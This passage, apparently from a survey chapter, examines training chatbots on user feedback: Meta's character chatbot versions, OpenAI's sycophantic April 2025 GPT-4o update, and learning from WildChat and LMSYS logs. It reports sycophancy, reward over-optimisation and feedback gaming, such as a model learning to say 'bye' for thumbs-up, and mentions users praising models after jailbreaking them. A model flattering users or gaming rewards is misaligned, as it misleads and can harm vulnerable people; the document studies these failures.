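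If each one-week gain had lasted, the eight results would compound to about 21% more breadth and 74% more depth. Some gains probably faded, because people often explore a new version more in its first week. Nie and colleagues show that overall engagement rose throughout the period, but say model updates don't account for all of the growth.

Pictures also contributed to the gains, alongside better conversation. Version 9 let users ask a character for pictures, and this feature alone raised breadth by 1.7%, the same as the whole version's gain. In version 10, characters began sending pictures unprompted when the model predicted that a picture would enrich the chat. The researchers describe these unprompted pictures as that version's main source of engagement.

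### Why version 12 failed

By the reward model's scores, version 12 beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time on users' conversations but only 43.7% of the time on internal testers' conversations. In the live test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%.

Nie and colleagues think reinforcement learning over-optimised the chatbot, pushing it towards answers unlike those the reward model could score reliably and fitting it too closely to the particular user conversations used to train that reward model. A win rate as high as 70% should have seemed suspicious, because real improvements between versions were small. Before the launch, human judges had preferred each new version to the last in only 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons, while the reward model's estimates were 53.6% to 57.6%.

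The researchers also cite excessive emoji use as a sign of the problem, but this evidence is less convincing. Their appendix shows emojis in 16.7% of answers from version 12 and 20.2% of answers from version 10, which did well.

After this failure, the team decided to keep reward-model win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%, and to treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning. According to Nie and colleagues, versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, but version 14 reached 68.1% on users' conversations and had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11, which exceeded 65% before the limit existed, was also among the best. A strict 65% limit on users' conversations would have stopped both of them, along with one bad version.

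The gap between the two win rates separates version 12 from the others more clearly, at 27 points compared with 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11. If the chatbot has really improved, its advantage should carry over at least partly to conversations with different people. But a rule based on one failure is only a reasonable guess, whichever number it uses.

### Why recent conversations helped

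The team also tested whether the prompts' age mattered. It trained two chatbots from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the one trained on newer prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

A prompt here is the whole conversation up to the user's latest message, including the chatbot's earlier answers. If an old version wrote those answers, the new chatbot is trained on continuing conversations it would not have had. Recent prompts contain the situations that the chatbot's own habits create, so training can correct those habits.

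Annotators' judgements also went out of date. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices with 72.5% accuracy on the September batch, but only 56% to 58% on the next three batches, where guessing would get 50%. On batches in which annotators chatted with the characters themselves, accuracy fell to 50% to 51%. Adding each new batch to the training data restored accuracy on that batch without much loss on the older ones. These results support the inference from Gao and colleagues' formula that fresh labels should help in repeated training.

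Chatbots can also pick up unwanted style from the recent conversations used to train them. In one experiment, the researchers hid all emojis from the reward model so that it couldn't favour them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of the earlier answers in its prompts. The team then cleaned up the prompts as well as the reward.

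### Lower scores in mathematics and coding

Version 7 scored lower than the original Llama model on every standard test that Nie and colleagues compared, and much lower on some. Its score fell from 68.0% to 50.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 86.0% to 66.6% on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. On easier school mathematics, it fell only from 95.1% to 92.3%.

The likely cause is training for short, casual conversation. Version 7's answers averaged about 59 tokens, or a few dozen words, which left little room for a proof. Public users' feedback can't have been the cause, because version 7 came before the public launch. By version 14, after the launch, MATH had partly recovered to 58.7% and general knowledge was slightly above the original Llama's level, but MBPP had fallen further, to 55.8%.

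Nie and colleagues weren't aiming for high scores, but they kept some of Llama's original training data to limit how far scores fell. People chatting with fictional characters may never need the model to write code. The same drop would matter more in a general assistant, whose users may want both sympathy and working code.

### Annotators or users?

Han and colleagues argue that the gap between annotators' guidelines and what users want matters more as a product reaches more people, whose goals, circumstances and values vary widely. They think developers should aim to give chatbot users "utility, delight, and trust". They treat a heart as a practical proxy for these that comes directly from users, and don't claim that it measures them all.

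Nie and colleagues had similar data but used it differently. They trained models to predict five user signals: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. The models for continuing and for thumbs-up mostly matched the annotators' reward model on which versions were better. But the researchers found them unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning, for four reasons.

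Users tend to give feedback late. If someone asks for help planning a party, a good chatbot may first ask how many guests are coming. The user answers, gets a plan and gives it a thumbs-up. The useful question gets no feedback, so the reward model learns to score an immediate long answer above a question.

Thumbs-up also cluster at the end of conversations, when people say thanks or goodnight. Meta AI learned to say "bye" from this pattern, which Nie and colleagues compare with ChatGPT's sycophancy problem.

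The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varies by activity. It differs between romantic role-play and image generation, for example, so a reward model can predict reactions from the type of activity rather than the quality of the response, as a model trained on hearts can.

Finally, the models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed. A happy user may give a thumbs-up to a mediocre answer because the previous three were good.

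Nie and colleagues kept two of the signal models, those for continuing the conversation and for giving a thumbs-up, as extra scores when choosing which candidate answers the chatbot should imitate. This limits the damage from a flawed signal. A reward model that gives goodbyes high scores can't add one if no candidate contains it. Reinforcement learning, however, can make a rare habit more common over thousands of steps. The team writes that how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning remains an open question.

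These four problems concern how feedback reaches the developer, and they don't refute Han and colleagues' claim that annotators and users want different things. Annotators also make errors. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs. A trained reward model predicted a randomly chosen annotator's preference only about 60% of the time, rising to about 71% on pairs where all three agreed. The annotators' reward model also favoured English answers to Hindi prompts. The team found this failure in live conversations and corrected it with new comparisons and training examples.

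Even the failure of version 12 doesn't settle the question. The chatbot had overfitted a reward model built mainly from annotators' preferences, so using annotators didn't prevent over-optimisation. The A/B test revealed the problem, but the user signal models apparently didn't, since their scores had also trended upwards from version 7 to version 12.

Meta's character team collected conversations from users, had annotators judge the answers, and used A/B tests to see whether users found the new version more engaging. This division of work seems sensible, since annotators can compare two answers to the same prompt and users' behaviour can show whether they come back. But it doesn't test the two sources fairly, which would require training two otherwise identical chatbots, one on each kind of judgement, and comparing them by a standard that favours neither.

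### Engagement and users' welfare

Han and colleagues counted heart reactions and Nie and colleagues measured user activity, but neither team measured whether its chatbot left people better off. Nie and colleagues describe the product as serving entertainment, social connection and well-being, but they published no measure of users' well-being.

Heart reactions rose most in relationship support, role-play and companionship, where a reply can easily please users at the time without helping them later. For example, a user who describes an argument with her sister may give a heart to a warm message that takes her side, whether or not it helps them reconcile.

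Tech Policy Press' *New Research Sheds Light on AI Companions* describes a survey of 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service similar to Meta's characters. Of these users, 244 also donated their chats. According to *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, which appears to cover the same research, greater use for companionship correlated with lower well-being. Unhappy people may be more likely to seek out a companion, so the correlation doesn't show that the chatbots did harm. Even so, a company can't take heavy use as a sign that its users are doing well.

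Engagement metrics can also hide problems unrelated to how much people enjoy a product. The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors* reports that Meta decided to block teenagers worldwide from its AI characters until a revised version was ready. In 2025 an internal document had revealed that Meta's guidelines allowed its chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with minors. There is no evidence that training for engagement caused those conversations, but if they brought the teenagers back, the chatbot would score higher on a test that counts active days and messages.

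*Position* recommends measuring outcomes such as regret and progress towards a person's goals days or weeks after a conversation. Companies would have to contact people again to do this. But as with the surveys that Kleinberg and colleagues suggest, Meta would need only enough replies to compare the groups in an A/B test.

A later experiment, reported in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), went partway towards this by examining what users said as well as how often they returned. It compared a chatbot trained on behavioural signals with the existing one for three weeks, with about 6,700 users in each group. Retention after seven days was 2.6 percentage points higher with the new chatbot, although people spent no more time in active conversation. In a sample of sessions, its users expressed more appreciation and less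 disagreement, but signs that they had gained an insight increased only slightly, from 3.71 to 3.94, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The drop in disagreement could mean that the answers were better or that the chatbot had become more agreeable.

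## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Test users liked the update, but it turned out to be far too agreeable. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two explanations that describe the company's training and review process in unusual detail.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI started releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was lavishing praise on them. When one user jokingly proposed opening a café that would serve soggy cereal, ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI writes that the model also validated people's doubts,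 fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This change took effect quickly because it required no retraining. On Monday the company began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May.

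Just before OpenAI restored the March version of GPT-4o, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" were too sycophantic, as Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that these updates included the March version, which staff called GG. The company didn't want to go back any further because GG was better than earlier versions at maths, science and coding.

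### How the update passed review

OpenAI builds each major update from many small changes to the training process, which it tests separately before combining them. It then runs the combined model through offline evaluations, fixed sets of test prompts covering subjects such as maths, coding and personality. Staff also talk to the model at length, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Safety tests can block a launch, but in April 2025 these mostly covered misuse by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. The last step is the A/B test on a small share of users.

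None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk, the company's published rules for its models discouraged the behaviour, and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work hadn't become part of the launch process. Good offline results were therefore weak evidence against sycophancy, since a chatbot that solves a coding problem gets full marks whether or not it also flatters the user.

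The A/B test results were also good. OpenAI tried several candidates on users, and a version that staff called HH was the clear favourite. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

One problem with this evidence is that OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs ratings and then counted thumbs ratings in the A/B test. If the model had learned to earn a thumbs-up by flattering people, flattery would also have raised its score in the test. Daily return is a separate measure, but it also favoured HH. In its April post, OpenAI said it had focused "too much on short-term feedback", but it would have picked the same model if it had judged long-term satisfaction by whether people came back.

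People in an A/B test also see only their own conversations. Someone whose business plan gets warm praise may conclude that it's a good plan. After the launch, users posted ChatGPT's answers online, where anyone could see that it was praising almost everything. This may partly explain why the public reaction was so different from the test results. But the complaints came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's most vocal users, so they don't prove that most people disliked the update.

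According to OpenAI's May post, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a much clearer warning from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and three employees said it set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. The two accounts could both be true if the team's discussion never reached the formal test results, but that would mean the review process left out its most useful finding.

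OpenAI launched the update because test users responded positively, and later said that launching it "was the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) took the May post as more evidence that the whole AI industry runs on "vibes". In this case, though, staff impressions were right despite the misleading numbers. That doesn't make such impressions reliable in general, because companies are unlikely to publish post-mortems about hunches that delayed a good model.

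### What the thumbs reward did

OpenAI says the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that in combination they "may have played a part" in the sycophancy. It believed that together the changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

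This is plausible because a new reward can outweigh an unchanged old one, as the business-plan example showed. But OpenAI didn't publish the rewards' weights or explain what the primary reward measures. It had also seen cases in which memory, the stored information about a user, made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin, who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". The company's quick fix on 27 April is hard to interpret because it could have removed a bad instruction or added one that counteracted bad training. Since OpenAI still replaced the model the next day, the prompt was probably not the only problem.

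OpenAI could have tested which changes contributed to the sycophancy by training the update three more times, leaving out one change each time (the thumbs reward, the memory changes or the fresher data), and measuring sycophancy in each version. Testing every combination of the three would take eight versions, and the update contained other changes too. OpenAI published no such comparison. Its earlier tests of the individual changes can't show which ones contributed, because they didn't measure sycophancy.

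People inside the company have blamed the ratings more firmly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that investigated HH concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior, said that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback, according to Georgetown Law. These accounts suggest that the thumbs reward is the most likely cause, although they don't show how much sycophancy would have remained without it.

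OpenAI's two posts also leave it unclear how new this use of ratings was. The April post describes thumbs ratings as one of the signals the company uses to teach its models, which sounds routine, but the May post says the update introduced "an additional reward signal." OpenAI may previously have used ratings only to find failures or choose examples for a model to imitate, in which case its first attempt to use them directly as a reward went wrong within days. Or it may already have been using user feedback as a reward in some form, and the April update went too far. The difference matters to developers deciding whether to use ratings at all.

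Not everyone blames feedback. In Expansión's *¿La IA te dice lo que quieres oír* (2026), the AI specialist Enrique Cortés-Rello argues that models learn to please people from human writing, and that there is no evidence that companies designed them to keep users hooked. The habit may well come from human writing, but GPT-4o had learned from human writing before April too, so this can't explain why the habit suddenly got worse. His claim about intent is stronger, because OpenAI's posts describe how the company trusted the wrong measurements, and nothing in them suggests that it meant to build a model that flattered users.

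### Training on head-to-head choices

Thumbs ratings may have been only a small part of the user feedback that went into GPT-4o. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that an internal shift towards user feedback had helped make the model sycophantic. The details come from unnamed people who worked on the model and appear in a longer version of the article, which Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

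According to these people, ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side, millions of times a day, and asked which they preferred. OpenAI then trained GPT-4o on the choices, using a method it called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. One of them described training a model to predict users' preferences, then using that model to "max out the score". This is the standard RLHF method with users in place of annotators. OpenAI's May post mentions side-by-side choices only as a way to evaluate models in A/B tests.

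Head-to-head choices avoid some of the problems Meta had with hearts, because both answers respond to the same prompt. They are also far more plentiful. If users answered one in ten of a million daily comparisons, OpenAI would collect 100,000 labels a day, as many as the hearts in Han and colleagues' entire training set. But the person who asked the question still chooses the answer, and Shapira and colleagues expect more sycophancy in that situation.

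Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on user signals reportedly showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Since OpenAI had trained the model to win this kind of vote, its success there is weak evidence that its answers were more useful.

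One person who had worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that it raised daily use by "a 'wow' bump", but OpenAI has published no figure. Engineers kept using these signals in later updates, even though some staff warned that relying on them too heavily could make the model unsafe.

If this account is right, OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on users' approval long before April 2025. That would help explain why Altman found more than one update too sycophantic. The thumbs reward would have added to an existing bias, and removing that reward would have solved only part of the problem.

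### Promises and commercial pressure

In the May post, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, take staff impressions more seriously, and let volunteers try some models before release. It would announce even subtle updates, since it hadn't properly announced this one. In the April post, it had promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to offer users a choice of personalities.

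Some of these changes are easy to see. OpenAI has since reported sycophancy results for a new model, and users can choose a style such as "Friendly" and adjust ChatGPT's warmth. The company told the Journal that it had changed its training so that user feedback wouldn't have too much influence, but it didn't say how much weight feedback gets or how it measures long-term satisfaction. The promise to block launches is the hardest to check from outside, because a company doesn't have to announce that it held back an update.

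In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to goals that included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and says it looks at whether people return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

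On 1 December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" and called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to people familiar with his memo cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). In the memo, which the Journal quotes, he asked for "better use of user signals" and gave topping LM Arena as an example of the intended result. The Journal's reporters interpreted this as a call to rely more on the kind of data that had made GPT-4o sycophantic. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* went further, saying that OpenAI was relying even more on user feedback even if this made its models more sycophantic.

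Altman's phrase "better use" could mean filtering the signals more carefully or giving them more weight. But the mention of LM Arena suggests more weight, because models reach the top of that site by winning users' votes. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI carefully balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, which lets it make ChatGPT warmer "without it becoming overly agreeable". In a public thread that OpenAI sent to Axios (*The 3 things keeping OpenAI's Sam Altman up at night*, 2025), Turley wrote that the company wanted ChatGPT to keep growing and to feel "even more intuitive and personal".

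Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks the company had enough warning. In 2020 she and her colleagues looked into Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to provide artificial friends, and found people relying on a model that hadn't been trained to give therapy. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her criticism extends beyond the thumbs reward, since it would also apply to a company that never trained on ratings but chose its models by how many people returned.

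### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. The company described the new model as "less effusively agreeable", and many users called it cold. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs. GPT-4o* reports that a slight majority of people who posted their results from an online blind test preferred GPT-5, but a substantial share chose GPT-4o. These people chose to take the test and share their results, so the exact split means little, but the results suggest that some people preferred GPT-4o's answers even when they couldn't see its name.

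The objections were often personal. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, says GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt and helped him repair his relationship with his parents, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, which republishes a later Wall Street Journal article. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a Syracuse University researcher's finding that about 27% of the #Keep4o campaign posts analyzed showed clear emotional attachment. Many of the other posters may have had more practical reasons, such as preferring the way GPT-4o helped them write.

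By February 2026, a California judge had combined 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, had mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. The plaintiffs' lawyers allege that GPT-4o's design put engagement before safety. OpenAI and others say it is unclear to what extent chatbots cause such crises, and whether the people affected would have become ill anyway. The April update alone can explain little of this, because it was live for only about four days. Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents sued after his suicide, had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, before the update.

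OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) gave low demand as a reason, since only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that the company had also found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm.

Estimates of how many people 0.1% represents vary widely. Fortune (2026) applied it to an estimated 100 million daily users and got 100,000 people. Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI αποσύρει το GPT-4o εν μέσω νομικών και κοινωνικών πιέσεων*, relaying a TechCrunch report, applied it to 800 million weekly users and got 800,000. The percentage understates the model's appeal because only paying customers could use it, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat.

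OpenAI says that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave users more control over warmth and enthusiasm. Within a year, OpenAI had acted on complaints that ChatGPT was too flattering and on complaints that it was too cold. Offering a choice of personalities lets OpenAI satisfy both groups without averaging their ratings into a single default. But it also lets people who want constant validation choose a warmer chatbot, when they may benefit more from a franker one.

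### Sycophancy in later models

GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, according to OpenAI's own figures. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites these figures in its summary of an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report. GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company retired it, Liberal.gr reports.

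Outside researchers have also found improvements. A team from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found that the later GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. In OpenAI's own simulations of long conversations about self-harm, its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of answers, up from 86% for an earlier model.

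Most of these tests concern people in serious distress, and a model could do well on them while still overpraising a mediocre cover letter. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist tested everyday cases. When she suggested that social media had made people happier, ChatGPT answered, "I agree with part of that". When she suggested in a new chat that it had made them lonelier, ChatGPT answered, "Broadly, yes". Both replies added qualifications, and the second claim may have better evidence, so the difference may not be flattery. Five informal tests can't show whether everyday sycophancy has fallen, and the Reddit users she quotes disagree about it.

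Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested GPT-5 in October 2025. They found that it was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but could not detect harmful patterns that developed over many messages. OpenAI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it had since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

OpenAI still uses feedback to test its models. In May 2026 it reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Using feedback this way is less likely to reward flattery, because users' complaints are used to choose the test questions and not to judge which new answer is better.

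Testing on flagged conversations can still exaggerate progress. If many of the flagged errors came from GPT-5.3 Instant, the test set is mostly questions that model had already got wrong. A new model with the same overall error rate would make different mistakes, so it would appear more accurate on this set. OpenAI also reported 52.5% fewer false claims on high-stakes questions in areas such as medicine and law, which suggests that the improvement didn't come only from choosing flagged conversations.

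## Learning from recorded conversations

Companies keep most of their users' conversations private, so researchers who want to learn from what users write back rely mainly on two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which each hold about a million conversations.

WildChat's creators collected its conversations by offering free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for permission to share the logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LM Arena. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, by three researchers at New York University (NYU), describes WildChat as closer to everyday use, with longer conversations and more complex tasks. Chatbot Arena's visitors came to test models, so LMSYS-Chat-1M has more edge cases and ill-defined requests.

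Neither collection is a random sample of chatbot users. People who share their conversations in exchange for free access probably leave out their most private problems. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025) used a language model to infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their past conversations. The model classified 84.5% as wanting serious, formal answers and 4.9% as wanting casual, friendly ones. These users seem to have little in common with the people who sent hearts to Meta AI during role-play and companionship conversations.

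The collections are also dated. WildChat's users talked to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and more than half of the LMSYS conversations in the NYU study involved Vicuna-13B, an early open model. Many of the complaints concern mistakes that newer models may no longer make.

### Reading the next message

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a birthday message for a colleague called Ana, and it writes a long, gushing poem. The user rephrases the request as "Write a short, friendly birthday message for Ana from work", and the chatbot writes three lines addressed to Anna. The user replies "It's Ana, with one n", which is a correction because it tells the chatbot what to change. The chatbot fixes the name in the first line but not in the last, and the user writes "Still wrong", which is a complaint without a correction.

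Researchers usually have a language model label such messages. The labels in the NYU study also include praise and requests for missing information. Labelling is easy when a message is known to contain feedback, but much harder when the model has to find the feedback in a whole conversation. On the harder task, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that the researchers had marked as feedback, and 39% of the messages it picked out contained none. Two of the researchers agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

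Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat's multi-turn conversations. Excluding opening requests, users moved on to something new in about 55% of messages and asked for another attempt with some feedback in 36%. They repeated the request without feedback in another 7%, and expressed praise or satisfaction in fewer than 2%. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were requests for another attempt with feedback. People who get what they want tend to leave or change the subject, so long conversations have often gone badly.

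The NYU team labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found even more feedback, in about 92% of follow-up messages. Nearly half of those messages came from the fifth turn or later, so a few long conversations largely determine the figure.

Refusals explain little of the dissatisfaction. They made up less than 3% of answers in both collections and were about as common before complaints as before other messages. Most complaints seem to be about answers that weren't good enough.

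Praise was harder to interpret. The prompts that led to praise were the best written on average in WildChat, perhaps because clear requests get good answers, but the worst written in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Many of the latter came from people who were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and praised it when it did. A developer who rewarded every praised answer in that dataset would therefore reward some of the answers they most wanted to prevent.

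### Why complaints helped only on short questions

Because of this problem with praise, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* focused on complaints. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, wrote new answers to requests where the user had complained about the old answer. In one condition it received only the request, and in another it also received the old answer and the complaint. The team then trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate 20,000 of the new answers.

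GPT-4 scored the models' answers to 80 short two-turn questions that people wrote for testing (MT-Bench) and 500 longer, more complex questions from real users (WildBench). The table shows the results of training on WildChat.

| Answers used for training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
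| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew a complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Much of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model, which requires no feedback. Using the complaint raised scores on MT-Bench but lowered them on WildBench, where Vicuna scored worse than before training. The pattern was similar with LMSYS-Chat-1M, except that using the complaint made no difference to Mistral's MT-Bench score. The team also tried training directly on which answers had drawn praise or complaints, without using the content of that feedback. This barely changed Vicuna's MT-Bench score and lowered its WildBench score.

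The researchers suggest two explanations. Targeted corrections may help only with easier tasks. Alternatively, WildBench requests are usually clear and complete, and a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow such requests less closely.

A later study, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), supports the second explanation. It used a model to classify whether complaints in real conversations raised points that would apply to anyone asking the same question. Only 47.9% were classified that way, and a human checker agreed with 86% of the model's classifications. In one example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. If a developer trains a chatbot on the original request paired with the vegan recipe, the chatbot learns to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta.

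The NYU team's own comparison of the new answers supports this. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, a reward model scored the complaint-based answer higher than the fresh one 19% of the time when given only the original request, and 48% of the time when also given the complaint. Much of what changed in response to the complaint made sense only to someone who had read the complaint.

### Rewriting the answer that drew a complaint

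Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tried to solve the pasta problem by telling the model whose preferences it was learning. For each WildChat user, a language model wrote a short description of the person's preferences, which the researchers call a persona. A persona might describe someone who likes statistics, or who wants step-by-step help with maths but quick answers to everyday questions.

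The researchers started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. When a user's message contained feedback, the model rewrote its previous answer to address it. The researchers discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. They then paired each remaining rewrite with its original and labeled the rewrite as the preferred answer.

They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model during training. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but calculates an answer's score from the chatbot's own probabilities:

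$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, p)}{\pi_0(y \mid x, p)}$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $p$ is the persona, and $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Training raises the rewrite's score above the original's. Because the persona is part of the input, the model can learn to suggest vegan recipes to people whose personas mention veganism.

Many messages get no useful reply, so Jin and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't need one. The model wrote 64 answers to each request, a ready-made reward model scored them using the persona, and the best and worst answers became the pair. In this version, users supply requests and a history but don't judge any answers.

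To test the results, they held out the last five conversations from each of 100 users. They then had o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, compare the new answers with ChatGPT's original ones, taking the user's history into account. They also used two standard benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, both judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
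|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Rewrites using feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |
| Reward model without persona | 47.9% | 77.0% | 64.4 |
| Reward model with persona | 51.3% | 77.9% | 64.3 |

On the held-out conversations, rewriting with feedback raised the win rate by 19.5 percentage points, while rewriting without feedback raised it by 13.8, so the users' feedback added 5.7 points. On the standard benchmarks, the feedback added about one point or less. The very high AlpacaEval scores come almost entirely from the ready-made reward model, since they barely change when the persona is removed.

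The filter contributed more to the improvement than the feedback did. Training on the rewrites raised the user-based score by 23.4 points with the filter, but only 2.5 without it. Users' complaints prompted the rewrites, and the filter used a reward model trained on other people's preferences to select which ones the model learned from.

Training on WildChat conversations from 1,268 people worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten, which suggests that a service with many occasional users may collect more useful training data than one with a few frequent users.

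To avoid training on GPT's answers, Jin and colleagues kept only the users' messages and had Llama fill in the chatbot's side of each conversation, which weakens the link to real users. A user who wrote "you forgot the dates" was complaining about ChatGPT's answer, but Llama's replacement may have included the dates. Llama worked from the surrounding messages, which should reduce such mismatches but can't rule them out.

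Jin and colleagues also report that feedback improved reasoning, raising average accuracy on four benchmarks of maths, science and general knowledge from 26.5% to 31.8%. No public collection of such conversations existed, so they simulated the users. In 10,000 wrong solutions to maths problems, a simulated user pointed to the faulty step without correcting it. Human experts had marked those steps in advance, so the complaints were far more reliable than those of a student stuck on the problem. The experiment is good evidence that accurate complaints can teach a model to reason better, but it can't show how often real users make them.

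### Comparing probabilities with and without the follow-up

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) presents a method based on a chatbot often being able to identify its mistakes once it has the user's reply. The method uses neither rewrites nor a reward model.

In their example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The chatbot replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only". The method puts the objection into the prompt, as a hint about what the user will say later, and recalculates how probable each word of the old answer would have been. For the $i$-th word or piece of a word, $y_i$, the training signal is

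$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

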